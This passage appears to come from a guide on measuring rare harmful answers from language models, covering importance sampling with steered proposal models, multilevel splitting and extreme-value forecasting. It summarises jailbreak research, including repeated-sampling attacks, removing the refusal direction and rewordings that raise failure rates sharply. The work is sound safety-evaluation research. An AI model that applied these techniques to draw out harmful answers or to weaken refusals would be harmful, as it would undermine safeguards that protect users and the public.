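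## Measuring rare harmful answers to a single prompt

A test on randomly drawn prompts usually takes one answer to each, so it can't show how often a model fails on any particular prompt. That rate is worth measuring for some prompts, such as a medical question that thousands of people ask or a request for help with a weapon. A tester could ask the same question many times, but by the rule of three, ruling out a failure probability of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 answers without a failure. Importance sampling can reduce that number by drawing answers from an altered copy of the model that fails often, then correcting the estimate for the alteration.

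### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues, whose work AISI helped fund through its Alignment Project, first gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, without any jailbreak. Each model answered each request once with greedy decoding, then 10,000 times at temperature 1.0.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
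|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of answers sampled per request also affected which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied on greedy answers. Llama looked safer with a few sampled answers per request, but after about 1,000, Qwen did.

Some of these failures may be judge errors, since 10,000 answers give the judge many chances to flag a refusal by mistake. The Olmo result suggests such errors are rare, because even if all of Olmo's flags were false and fell evenly across requests, the judge would be wrong only about once in 50,000 answers. But judges can make more mistakes on one model's refusals than on another's, so people would have to read the flagged answers to determine how much of Llama's 74% comes from judge errors.

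The share of requests that fail at least once also doesn't show how likely each request is to fail. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* makes this point about its own test of 100 answers per request. A request that draws a harmful answer half the time and one that draws it once in 5,000 tries would probably both count as failures in the table, though the first produces harmful answers 2,500 times as often.

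### Repeated sampling as part of an attack

Attackers can also exploit rare answers. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer and colleagues treat an attack as dividing limited computation between improving the prompt and sampling more answers. Across five attacks, one step of improving the prompt took between 35 and 392 times as much computation as sampling one more 256-token answer. Yet attacks that optimize a prompt typically generate only one answer at the end, using greedy decoding.

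Drawing more answers raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points with the same amount of computing, or cut the computing needed for the same result by up to a factor of 100. Drawing 100 to 200 answers usually matched the standard attacks with the least computing. The models' robustness rankings also changed with the number of answers. Against a gradient-guided attack, Gemma 3 1B looked more robust than Llama 3.1 8B when the researchers drew one answer per request, but less robust when they drew 50.

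As the gradient-guided attack improved its prompt, refusals became rarer, but the other answers did not become more harmful. This suggests that the harmful answers were already in the model's output distribution and that the attack mainly made refusals less likely.

Searching for better prompts is still useful even when each request can be repeated many times. With unaltered requests and 1,000 answers to each, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer to 65% of requests. With an optimized prompt, that figure rose to 84% with only 50 answers to each. Raising the temperature didn't make up the difference, because the success rate peaked near a temperature of 1.0 and then fell sharply as the answers became incoherent. All the models tested had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the best way to divide a budget between repeating requests and optimizing prompts may differ for larger models.

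### Deriving the estimate

Let *t*(*a*) be the probability that the target model gives answer *a* to the prompt, and let *h*(*a*) be 1 if the judge flags the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The per-prompt failure probability *p* is the expected value of *h*, which is the total probability of all the answers the judge would flag:

*p* = Σ *t*(*a*) × *h*(*a*).

Now let *q*(*a*) be the probability that the altered copy, called the proposal model, gives the same answer. Multiplying and dividing each term by *q*(*a*) leaves the sum unchanged:

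*p* = Σ *q*(*a*) × [*t*(*a*) / *q*(*a*)] × *h*(*a*).

The failure probability is therefore also the expected value of [*t*(*a*) / *q*(*a*)] × *h*(*a*) for answers drawn from the proposal model. The ratio *t*(*a*) / *q*(*a*) is the answer's weight. A tester draws *k* answers from the proposal model, adds up the weights of the flagged ones and divides by *k*:

estimate = (1/*k*) × Σ weight(*aᵢ*) × *h*(*aᵢ*).

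If the proposal model gives a particular harmful answer 3,000 times as often as the target model does, each appearance of that answer counts as 1/3,000 of a failure. To calculate this weight, software runs the finished answer through both models, multiplies together the token probabilities from each, and divides the target's product by the proposal model's. The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal model can produce every harmful answer that the target can.

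### A worked example

Suppose a tester draws 500 answers from the proposal model. The judge flags 150 of them, and their average weight is 0.000333:

150 × 0.000333 / 500 ≈ 0.0001.

The target model therefore gives a harmful answer about once in 10,000 tries. If the tester had drawn 500 answers from the target itself, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones. The rule of three would then have shown only that the probability of a harmful answer was below about 0.6%.

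How precise the estimate is depends on how often the proposal model fails and how much the weights vary. A variance formula in Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, gives a relative standard error of

√[(1 − *r* + *v*) / (*r* × *k*)],

where *r* is the share of the proposal model's answers that are failures, and *v* is the variance of those failures' weights divided by the square of their mean. In the example, *r* is 0.3. If all 150 weights were equal, *v* would be zero and the standard error about 7% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 2.1 million answers to do as well.

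Weights are rarely that even. One more flagged answer with a weight of 0.5 would add 0.5 / 500 = 0.001 to the estimate, making it about 11 times as large. A weight of 0.5 means the alteration made that answer only twice as likely under the proposal model as under the target.

It is more dangerous when such answers exist but don't turn up in the test. Suppose they make up nine-tenths of the target's failures. Their probability is then 0.00009 under the target and 0.00018 under the proposal model. About 91% of tests with 500 answers would contain none of them and give an estimate ten times too low, and the other 9% would give one much too high. The estimate would still be right on average, but that is little help to a team that runs the test only once.

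### Building the proposal model

A good proposal model fails often, but in the same ways as the target. Angell and colleagues make theirs by activation steering, which changes a model's behavior by altering its activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. The difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests gives a direction associated with refusal. Partly removing that direction produces a copy that refuses less but otherwise resembles the original. For sycophancy and hallucination, they take the difference between activations from answers that show the trait and answers that don't, then add it to the model's activations.

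Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but they become less like the target's own. Two adjustments keep the copy close to the target. One is to mix the models at every token:

mixed probability = (1 − *α*) × steered probability + *α* × target probability.

With *α* = 0.1, the mixed model gives every token at least a tenth of the probability the target gives it, so no single token can multiply the weight by more than ten, though several unlikely tokens in a row together can.

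The other adjustment is to switch models partway through the answer. The steered copy writes the opening and the target writes the rest, so every token after the switch has a ratio of one and leaves the weight unchanged. This works well for harmful requests, because the opening often determines whether the model refuses. It would work less well for finding an error such as a misplaced decimal point, because errors that arise after the switch are as rare as they are when the target writes the whole answer.

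The best possible proposal model would give only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the target. Nobody can build it without already knowing what those answers are, so Angell and colleagues use the cross-entropy method to find the closest available substitute. They draw trial answers with randomly chosen settings for steering strength, mixing and switching, and weight the harmful ones back to the target. They then choose the settings that maximize

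Σ weight(*aᵢ*) × *h*(*aᵢ*) × log *q*(*aᵢ*).

This favors a proposal model that gives high probability to the harmful answers the target is most likely to produce. The researchers can score each group of settings on the trial answers they already have. They tuned the settings on a tenth of the requests and used one proposal model per target for all the requests. For every target, the chosen settings gave a smaller error than the other steering strengths they tried.

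### What the method achieved

The researchers drew 1,000 answers per request from each proposal model and compared the estimates with those from 10,000 plain answers. Most agreed closely. Importance sampling matched the estimates from plain answers with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and the researchers found more requests with some chance of harm using 500 answers from the proposal model than using 1,000 plain answers.

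This saving is far below the 4,000-fold saving that equal weights would give in the worked example, which suggests that uneven weights remove most of the potential gain. Part of the difference may also arise because the average includes requests on which the model failed often enough for plain sampling to work well.

The evidence is weakest for the rarest failures. An estimate of one in 10,000 from 10,000 plain samples rests on a single flagged answer, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 in 10,000. The averages exclude requests with no flagged answers, because there was nothing to compare. The paper also estimates a probability of five in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, which is too low to confirm with any practical amount of plain sampling.

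The method also worked on harmless but leading prompts, so it isn't limited to requests a model should refuse. One prompt asked about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which does not exist. The researchers tested two models on 20 such prompts for hallucination and 20 for sycophancy. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer failure.

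### What can go wrong

A single judge error can make the estimate much too high. In the worked example, the 350 safe answers have an average weight of about 1.4, because the proposal model refuses less often than the target. If the judge wrongly flags one typical refusal, the error adds 1.4 / 500 ≈ 0.003 to the estimate, about 30 times the true probability. This happens because importance sampling estimates how often the judge would flag the target's answers, including the ones it flags by mistake. People should therefore read the flagged answers with the largest weights first, which takes little time and would catch the errors that affect the estimate most.

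Longer answers make the weights less stable, because each weight is a product of one ratio per token. Suppose the ratio averages 0.95 per token in one harmful answer and 0.90 in another. Their weights differ by a factor of less than two after ten tokens, but by more than 200 after 100 tokens. Angell and colleagues tested single-turn answers from models that did not reason first. They show how to extend the formula to reasoning and conversations, but both extensions involve multiplying many more ratios. The extension to conversations also requires a model of what the user would say next.

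A common check on the weights is the effective sample size, the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares. For 150 equal weights, it is 150. Adding the answer with a weight of 0.5 lowers it to about 1.2, a clear warning. But if that answer never appears in the sample, it stays at 150. So, as Yang and colleagues stress, a high effective sample size can't prove that the proposal model covers every way the target can fail.

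They also point out that Angell and colleagues need examples of the failure so they can steer the model and choose its settings. Examples are easy to get for refusals, since testers already have plenty of harmful answers, but would be harder to get for a failure nobody has seen yet.

A team can make its estimate more credible by trying its proposal model on a prompt that draws harmful answers about 1% of the time, where plain sampling gives a reliable answer to compare against. It can also build a second proposal model differently and compare the two estimates. Disagreement would reveal a problem, but both models could still miss the same failures. The team should report how much of the estimate comes from the single largest weight. The estimate applies only to the exact wording tested, since rewording a request can change its failure probability by orders of magnitude.

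### Other ways to reach rare answers

Several research teams have since tried to avoid these problems. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) use the safety training itself to make the copy. They compare token probabilities before and after the training, then reverse the change and keep going in that direction until failures become common.

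The main example is an ordinary programming task. A model must complete a line of code that compares two secret tokens, and the time the comparison takes must not reveal anything about them. The model fails if it writes a plain equality test. It typically never failed in 2,000 answers, either before or after training on secure code, so direct testing on that scale couldn't show whether the training had helped, though a few hundred thousand answers showed that it had.

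ALE measures the failure rate in the amplified model, estimates how fast the logarithm of the rate changes with amplification, and extrapolates linearly back to the target. In 37 of 41 tests, the result was within a factor of three of a direct measurement. With about 1,000 judged answers, it could estimate rates down to about one in 100,000.

Reichherzer and colleagues also applied importance weights to the same answers. Weighting was more accurate than extending the line for short expressions, which failed in only one way. Longer functions could fail in several ways, and the weighted estimates were sometimes far off because the amplified model did not produce every kind of failure. Extending the line avoided those large errors, but it relies on the rate continuing to change at the same pace beyond the measured range.

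Yang and colleagues retrain the copy's weights instead of steering its activations. They tested more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. Most were the appearance of a particular token, because the researchers could calculate those probabilities accurately by other means. For the rarest events on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 128 answers were typically enough for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. Retraining is worthwhile only when the failure is rare. In one group of tests, plain sampling took less computation overall for an event with a probability of one in 10,000, but retraining took less at one in 33,000. The method also needs a signal to guide the training toward the failure, which is harder to devise for harmful advice than for a single token.

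*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples answers from the target model itself rather than from an altered copy. The model writes many answers at once. At intervals, the software groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in failure, copies those in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones. It then adjusts the answers' weights so that each group keeps its total probability.

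In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the new method's estimates were off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. This is weak evidence that the new method is better. Two of the three failures had probabilities of 2.6% and 3.8%, high enough that plain sampling with the same budget would typically have been off by only 7% to 9%. The steered copy also produced those two failures about as rarely as the target did, so it was hardly a fair example of a proposal model.

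Liu and colleagues also drew samples for one definition of failure, then lowered the judge's threshold and reused them. The estimate from the steered copy was 58% too low, because the copy had been tuned to produce the original failures. Estimates from their own method, which samples from the target, remained accurate to within a few percent in most versions. A team that changes its definition of failure after sampling from a steered copy should therefore tune a new copy.

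*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a Markov chain, in which each answer is a revision of the one before. The software cuts an answer at some point, has the target model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the revision by a rule that favors more extreme scores. The researchers gradually strengthen this preference, then combine the samples from every stage to reconstruct the original probabilities.

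They tried this on a model with eight million parameters that writes children's stories, measuring how often its text was very hard to read. Over about 400 million tokens, the chain produced text that was harder to read than any from a similar amount of plain sampling. Doubling the length of the run still changed some of the estimates for the rarest text by about their own size, so those estimates are reliable only to the nearest order of magnitude.

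The chain needs a score that rises gradually as an answer gets closer to failure. Reading difficulty provides such a score, but a judge that returns only "harmful" or "safe" scores all safe answers the same, so it can't guide the chain towards a harmful one. When Yang and colleagues tested the method on their token events, it estimated the probabilities of moderately common events well but found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

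| Method | How it reaches failures | Access it needs | Rarest failures checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Steers the model's activations | Weights | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Reverses the effect of safety training | Token probabilities from before and after training | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Yang and colleagues | Retrains a copy of the model | Weights | About 1 in a billion, for single tokens |
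| Liu and colleagues | Copies promising unfinished answers | Activations, for the best results | About 1 in 80,000, on a small story model |
| Dorman and colleagues | Revises answers toward extreme scores | The ability to continue a partly written answer | About 1 in 100,000, for single tokens |

Angell and colleagues' method is a reasonable first choice for a harmful request to a model whose weights are available, because it has the most direct evidence on harmful answers. A developer that still has the version of the model from before safety training can use ALE as a check. None of these methods has yet been shown to measure realistic harmful answers from a leading commercial model.

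### Testing with only a chat interface

An institute that can only send prompts and read answers can't calculate importance weights, but it can send the same prompt many times. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that judging each prompt by a single answer misclassified 7.6% of them. The institute should start a new conversation each time, keep the settings fixed, and report the number of failures and answers for each prompt. If it gets no failures in 10,000 answers, it can estimate that the probability of failure is below 0.03%. At one cent per answer, that test costs $100 for one prompt, or about $31,000 for a set of 313.

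A limited budget can find more failures if it is spent in stages. The institute can draw a few answers to every prompt, then choose some of the prompts that haven't failed and draw more answers to those. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) ranks the prompts that haven't failed using the early results and what the prompts have in common. This is a good way to find failures, but the prompts it selects are more likely to fail than the rest, so their average failure rate can't be used as an estimate for the whole set.

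Rare-event methods can also work through a chat interface if the tester varies the prompt instead of the answer. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme answers, make variations of them and repeat. If each round keeps the top tenth, four rounds reach behavior with a probability of about one in 10,000. They tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 this way, using as few as 200 answers per estimate.

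But they measured excessively long answers, which a program can score by counting tokens. Harm is much harder to score on a scale. They also generated their prompts from a mathematical rule for combining tokens, and they warn that the results don't estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use.

Dorman and colleagues say their method could run through a standard API, because it needs no weights or token probabilities. The API would have to let the tester write the beginning of an answer for the model to continue, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. Angell and colleagues suggest that future proposal models might need only this ability and the tested model's token probabilities. An institute negotiating access could ask for both, since they reveal much less than the weights would.

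The institute could also supply the prompts and ask the developer to run the importance sampling. The developer would return each answer from the proposal model with its importance weight, and the institute could then judge the answers and calculate the estimate without seeing the model's weights. To check the developer's work, the institute could include some prompts that produce harmful answers often enough to measure through the chat interface, and compare that measured rate with the estimate.

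## Estimating and forecasting failures across many prompts

A precise estimate of the failure probability for one prompt can be wrong by a factor of thousands when the same question is reworded. Angell and colleagues had a separate model reword harmful requests 25 times each, including one that asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. For the original wording, Llama 3.1 8B's failure probability, estimated by importance sampling, was about 1 in 7 million. For a rewording that changed "How can I" to "What strategies can I employ to" and "because of" to "on account of", the estimated probability was about 1 in 700, or 10,000 times as high.

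The higher figure is the more reliable of the two. A tester can confirm a probability of 1 in 700 by plain sampling of a few thousand answers, and the researchers found that the rewordings with the highest estimates did produce harmful answers sooner this way. The lower figure could be too low if the proposal model missed some of the ways Llama fails. The rewording is also the worst of 25, so a typical one would raise the failure probability less. Even so, if users chose each of the 25 rewordings equally often and the other 24 never failed, the average failure probability would still be about 1 in 18,000, or 400 times the estimate for the original.

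A tester also can't reuse the worst wording from one model on every other model, because the most harmful rewording of this request was different for each of the three models in the paper's examples. A claim about how often a model fails therefore has to cover many prompts. The two main ways to make such a claim are to search for failing prompts and correct for the search, or to measure a sample of prompts and extrapolate to a larger number.

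### Turning a search into an estimate

The importance weights that correct for an altered model can also correct for an altered choice of prompts. If a search is 1,000 times as likely as ordinary users to produce a prompt, each failure on that prompt counts as 1/1,000 of a failure.

To calculate this weight, the tester needs to know how likely the prompt is in ordinary use and how likely the search was to produce it. Most attacks provide neither number. An expert red-teamer can't say how likely they were to write a particular prompt, and a gradient-guided attack usually returns only the best string it found. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an estimation method if the tester can calculate the ratio of these two probabilities. In practice, this means redesigning the attack to sample prompts with known probabilities.

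Both numbers are easy to get in a simulator, where researchers choose the distribution of inputs themselves. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) tested agents that drove a simulated car or kept a simulated humanoid standing. Each run began from a random track or pose. A typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 runs, and its whole training had taken only 300,000 runs, so there were too few falls to learn from. They instead trained a program to predict failures using records of earlier, weaker versions of the agent, which fell much more often.

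The search drew many random starting conditions and ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk of failure. It found a failure in a median of 33 runs for the humanoid, compared with 110,000 for random testing, and five runs for the car, compared with 1,000.

To estimate the failure rate, they also drew starting conditions at random, but kept each one with a probability proportional to the square root of its predicted failure probability. They then reweighted the results to match the original distribution. If the predictions are right, the square root gives the most precise estimate. For a language model, a prompt with a 1% chance of failure would appear in the test ten times as often, relative to its share of ordinary use, as one with a 0.01% chance.

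| Task | Simulated car | Simulated humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Finding one failure: random testing | 1,000 runs | 110,000 runs |
| Finding one failure: with the predictor | 5 runs | 33 runs |
| Estimating the rate to within a factor of three, 95% of the time: random testing | 11,000 runs | 510,000 runs |
| The same estimate with the predictor | 750 runs | 15,000 runs |

For the humanoid, the predictor made finding a failure about 3,000 times more efficient, but estimating the failure rate only 34 times more efficient. The gain was smaller for estimation because an estimate has to include every kind of failure in the right proportion, while a search needs only one failure. A red team that breaks a model quickly may therefore still need a long time to measure how often the model fails.

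The estimate also helped the researchers choose between agents. They compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different stages of training. After 500,000 runs of random testing, 36 had never failed, so the results gave no way to rank them. Using the predictor, the researchers picked a version over three times as reliable as the one they would have chosen by random testing.

Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler search, rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. It was often much faster than random testing, but for one humanoid agent it found no failures, because the agent had learned to handle those starts while still falling from others. A developer that retests a model only on old jailbreaks could likewise miss the failures that remain.

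The predictor is useful only if the weaker versions fail in roughly the same ways as the final one. As a precaution, the researchers suggest also running plain random tests and using their estimate if they find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing.

### Rare tokens in small language models

Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, tried the approach on language models with one, two and four layers, which are far smaller than any commercial model. They wrote eight rules for generating random prompts, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code and lists of Spanish words. Each rule draws every token independently, so the probability of a prompt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

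They measured how often a model gave a particular token its highest score as the next token. For each model and rule, they picked 256 tokens for which this probability was known to be between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 model calls, and plain sampling would almost never have produced the event in that many calls.

Two of their methods search for prompts. The first changes how often each token appears at each position in the prompt:

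new probability ∝ original probability × exp(*s*/*T*).

Here *s* is a gradient-based estimate of how much the token would raise the target's score, and *T* sets how strongly the search favors tokens with a higher *s*. The program draws prompts from the new distribution, recalculates *s* and repeats. This method treats each position separately, so it can miss cases where the output depends on a combination of tokens, such as when a model produces the target only if the last two tokens match.

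The second method takes a random walk through prompts, replacing one token at a time. The software uses the gradient to choose candidate replacements, then accepts or rejects each one by a rule that fixes how often the walk visits each prompt in the long run. Wu and Hilton adapted this method from Zou and colleagues' gradient-guided jailbreak search, but their version sometimes moves to a worse prompt, which lets them weight the results.

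In the other two methods, which the researchers call activation extrapolation, they run random prompts instead of searching for failing ones, and record the activations just before the model scores the next token. One method splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. With 65,536 prompts, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and the estimate is the share in which the target token would get the highest score. This assumes that the two parts vary independently, but uncorrelated parts may still be dependent. The other method, which is the simplest, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and uses the curve to estimate the chance that the gap closes.

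Both search methods were more accurate than recombining activations, followed by the bell curve, which was barely more accurate than guessing the same probability for every token. Changing each position separately worked better on the smaller models, and the random walk worked better on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. The best method also varied with the type of prompt.

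These results probably overstate the accuracy of all four methods. Before scoring the estimates, Wu and Hilton adjusted them with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, partly because their measure of error is undefined for an estimate of zero. Someone testing a real model would not have those true probabilities. The ranking shows which methods provide the most information about rare events, but the unadjusted estimates could be much less accurate.

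### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds no failing prompt gives an estimate of zero because it has no weights to add up. The rule of three doesn't apply in its usual form because the prompts didn't come from ordinary use, and the search may have rarely tried the kinds of prompts that fail. A tester can still calculate an upper limit on the failure rate, but only after establishing how large the weights could be.

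Wu and Hilton give an extreme example of a rare output that no practical search could find. Suppose a model calculates SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a random-looking string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a chosen string would take an impractical amount of computing. But if we treat the output as random, we can easily estimate the probability that a random input produces that string, which is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation, although it did worse in their tests, because it could provide new ways to make rare failures less likely. Search essentially offers the existing remedy of training the model on the failing prompts it finds.

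Another way to avoid estimates of zero is to learn from near misses. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, used a technique called multilevel splitting to estimate how often random inputs make a network break a rule. It needs a score that rises as an input gets closer to breaking the rule and reaches zero when the rule breaks. The procedure is:

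1. Draw a large number of random inputs, such as 10,000, and score them.
2. Set a threshold that the top tenth of them reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again, then make small random changes to the copies, rejecting any change that takes a copy below the threshold.
4. Repeat with a higher threshold until it reaches zero, then multiply together the shares that passed each threshold.

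If a tenth of the remaining inputs pass each of the first four thresholds and 30% of the last group break the rule, the estimate is 0.1⁴ × 0.3 = 0.00003, or 3 in 100,000. Each step only requires measuring events that happen at least one time in ten.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had proved that 172 of 500 rules for the network could be broken. Splitting found violations of all 172, while plain sampling with ten billion inputs per rule missed eight of the rarest. A typical run took about three seconds with splitting and three minutes with plain sampling.

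If a rule can't be broken, the thresholds would keep rising without ever reaching zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the running estimate falls below a minimum chosen in advance, and return zero. A result of zero means that the failure is probably rarer than the minimum, but it could still exist. That may be good enough when inputs arise by chance, but they caution that it may not be when an attacker chooses the inputs, because an attacker needs only one failing input, however rare.

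Splitting is harder to use on text because a prompt can't change by a tiny amount the way a picture can. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026), Parulekar and Liu apply it to the model's activations instead. They fit a distribution to the activations that random prompts produce, then split on how far the target token's score is above the highest score of any other token. On Wu and Hilton's models and tokens, this mostly avoided the estimates of zero that prompt searches gave for the rarest events.

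However, the result depends on the fitted distribution, and the sampler can reach activations that no actual prompt would produce. For random hexadecimal strings, a poor fit in the tails led to some severe underestimates. Parulekar and Liu call their estimates diagnostic evidence and warn against treating them as certified limits. They tested no model larger than Wu and Hilton's four-layer model.

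### Choosing which errors to avoid

Whether the new method is better depends on which errors matter most. Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the formula

true/estimate − ln(true/estimate) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low scores 10 − 2.3 − 1 = 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 0.1 + 2.3 − 1 = 1.4. The underestimate is therefore nearly five times as bad as the overestimate, and an estimate of zero is infinitely bad.

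Parulekar and Liu propose an error measure that stays finite at zero and lets the user adjust how heavily it penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. When they penalized both about equally, splitting on activations beat every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombining activations on the two-layer model. When they penalized underestimates as heavily as Wu and Hilton had, recombining activations beat splitting. Recombining tends to overestimate the rarest events, and this setting penalizes overestimates only lightly.

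A developer trying to rule out a catastrophic behavior has good reason to prefer the method that overestimates. A team with hundreds of possible failures and time to investigate only a few might prefer the other, because false alarms would waste that time. Both should choose a measure before comparing methods, so that they can't pick the measure that favors the method they already like.

| Method | How it learns about rare failures | Main weakness |
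|---|---|---|
| Weighted search over prompts | Finds prompts that cause them | Returns zero if it finds none |
| Recombining activations | Mixes parts of activations from random prompts | Tends to overestimate the rarest events |
| Splitting on inputs | Moves toward failure through near misses | Needs a gradual score and inputs that can change slightly |
| Splitting on activations | Does the same inside the model | Depends on the fitted distribution |

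Using these methods to estimate a commercial model's ordinary failures would take two big steps. The first is to replace random tokens with realistic prompts. Nobody has a formula for the probability that a user will send a particular message. Wu and Hilton suggest generating the prompts with a second language model, which would supply probabilities, but the estimate would then apply to that model's prompts, which may differ from those users send. The second step is to look for harmful answers instead of a single token. Wu and Hilton propose having another model judge the output, but its errors would then affect the estimate.

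### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, avoid the need for weights. They measure the failure probability of each prompt in a random sample, look at how quickly the worst ones get worse as the sample grows, and extend the trend. Each prompt with failure probability *p* gets the score

−ln(−ln *p*).

The score rises with *p*, and any score converts back to a probability between zero and one, so the forecast can't exceed 100%. The next step uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. For a wide range of distributions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel distribution, one of the three. Then, for high scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit this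 line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it.

Suppose a team measures 1,000 prompts. The worst fails once in 10,000 answers, and the tenth worst fails once in a million. The tenth worst of 1,000 is about as bad as the worst of a typical 100, so these two prompts show what happens when the number of prompts grows tenfold. In base-10 logarithms, −log *p* falls from 6 to 4, a drop of one-third. On a straight line, it falls by another third with every further tenfold increase:

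| Number of prompts | −log₁₀ *p* for the worst prompt | Failure probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1.7% |

The team would expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to fail about 1.7% of the time, although no prompt it tested failed more than 0.01% of the time.

If each of the 100,000 prompts is sent once, adding up their failure probabilities along the same line gives about 0.1 expected failures. The average failure rate is therefore about one in a million, far below 1.7%, and the chance of at least one failure is about 10%. The 1.7% matters most if someone can identify the worst prompt and send it repeatedly.

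The forecast is sensitive to small changes in the sample. If the worst of the 1,000 prompts had failed once in 100,000 answers instead of once in 10,000, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts would be 0.03%, about 50 times lower. Fitting the line to ten prompts instead of two makes it steadier, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts still depend on which prompts are sampled.

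The straight line is also an assumption. The researchers justify it partly by analogy with the regular way language models improve with more training. When they plotted failure probabilities measured by repeated sampling, many results were close to a straight line at the high end, but some were not.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main test covered 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that does not refuse requests wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the answer. Jones and colleagues fitted their line to samples of 100 to 1,000 of these prompts and forecast the highest score among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared this method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the sampled prompts instead of concentrating on the highest.

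The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. This advantage matters because a forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

On average, the forecasts were off by 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Increasing the sample from 100 prompts to 1,000 reduced the average error by roughly 0.7 powers of ten.

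To save computation, the researchers in this test measured only the probability that the model would reply with one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information. A single run of the model gives this probability exactly, but the measure excludes every other way of conveying the same facts.

They therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, drawing at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counting any answer that contained a certain keyword as a failure. These forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. When the worst prompt's failure probability passed 50% only in the larger set, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. But the largest forecast covered just 10,000 prompts, and a keyword match can count a refusal that mentions the word.

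Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to plan attacks. A red team with a fixed budget could have a cheap model write many prompts or an expensive one write fewer. The forecasts identified the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the choice changed the worst prompt's failure probability by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. The benefit is modest, but forecasting takes little extra work once a team has measured a few hundred prompts from each model.

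Importance sampling can replace the fixed sentence with any answer that a judge would flag, as Angell and colleagues demonstrated with their reworded requests. They used a random 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to forecast how the other 70% would behave. If a share *F* of prompts have a failure probability at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new prompts exceeds it is

1 − *F*ⁿ.

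For example, if one prompt in 1,000 fails more than 10% of the time, a set of 1,000 new prompts has a 63% chance of including at least one that does. The forecasts closely matched the results on the held-out rewordings at several thresholds.

This was an easy test, because the random split put rewordings of almost every request in both the evaluation group and the held-out group. The chance that all 25 rewordings of a given request were held out is 0.7²⁵, or about 1 in 7,500. The result is evidence that forecasts work for new wordings of familiar requests. Testing whether they work for new requests would require holding out all 25 rewordings of some requests together.

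### When deployment brings different prompts

Both forecasts assume that test prompts and real users' prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption. They varied the number of prompts but not the kind, and they note that attackers may adapt and users may find new uses for a model.

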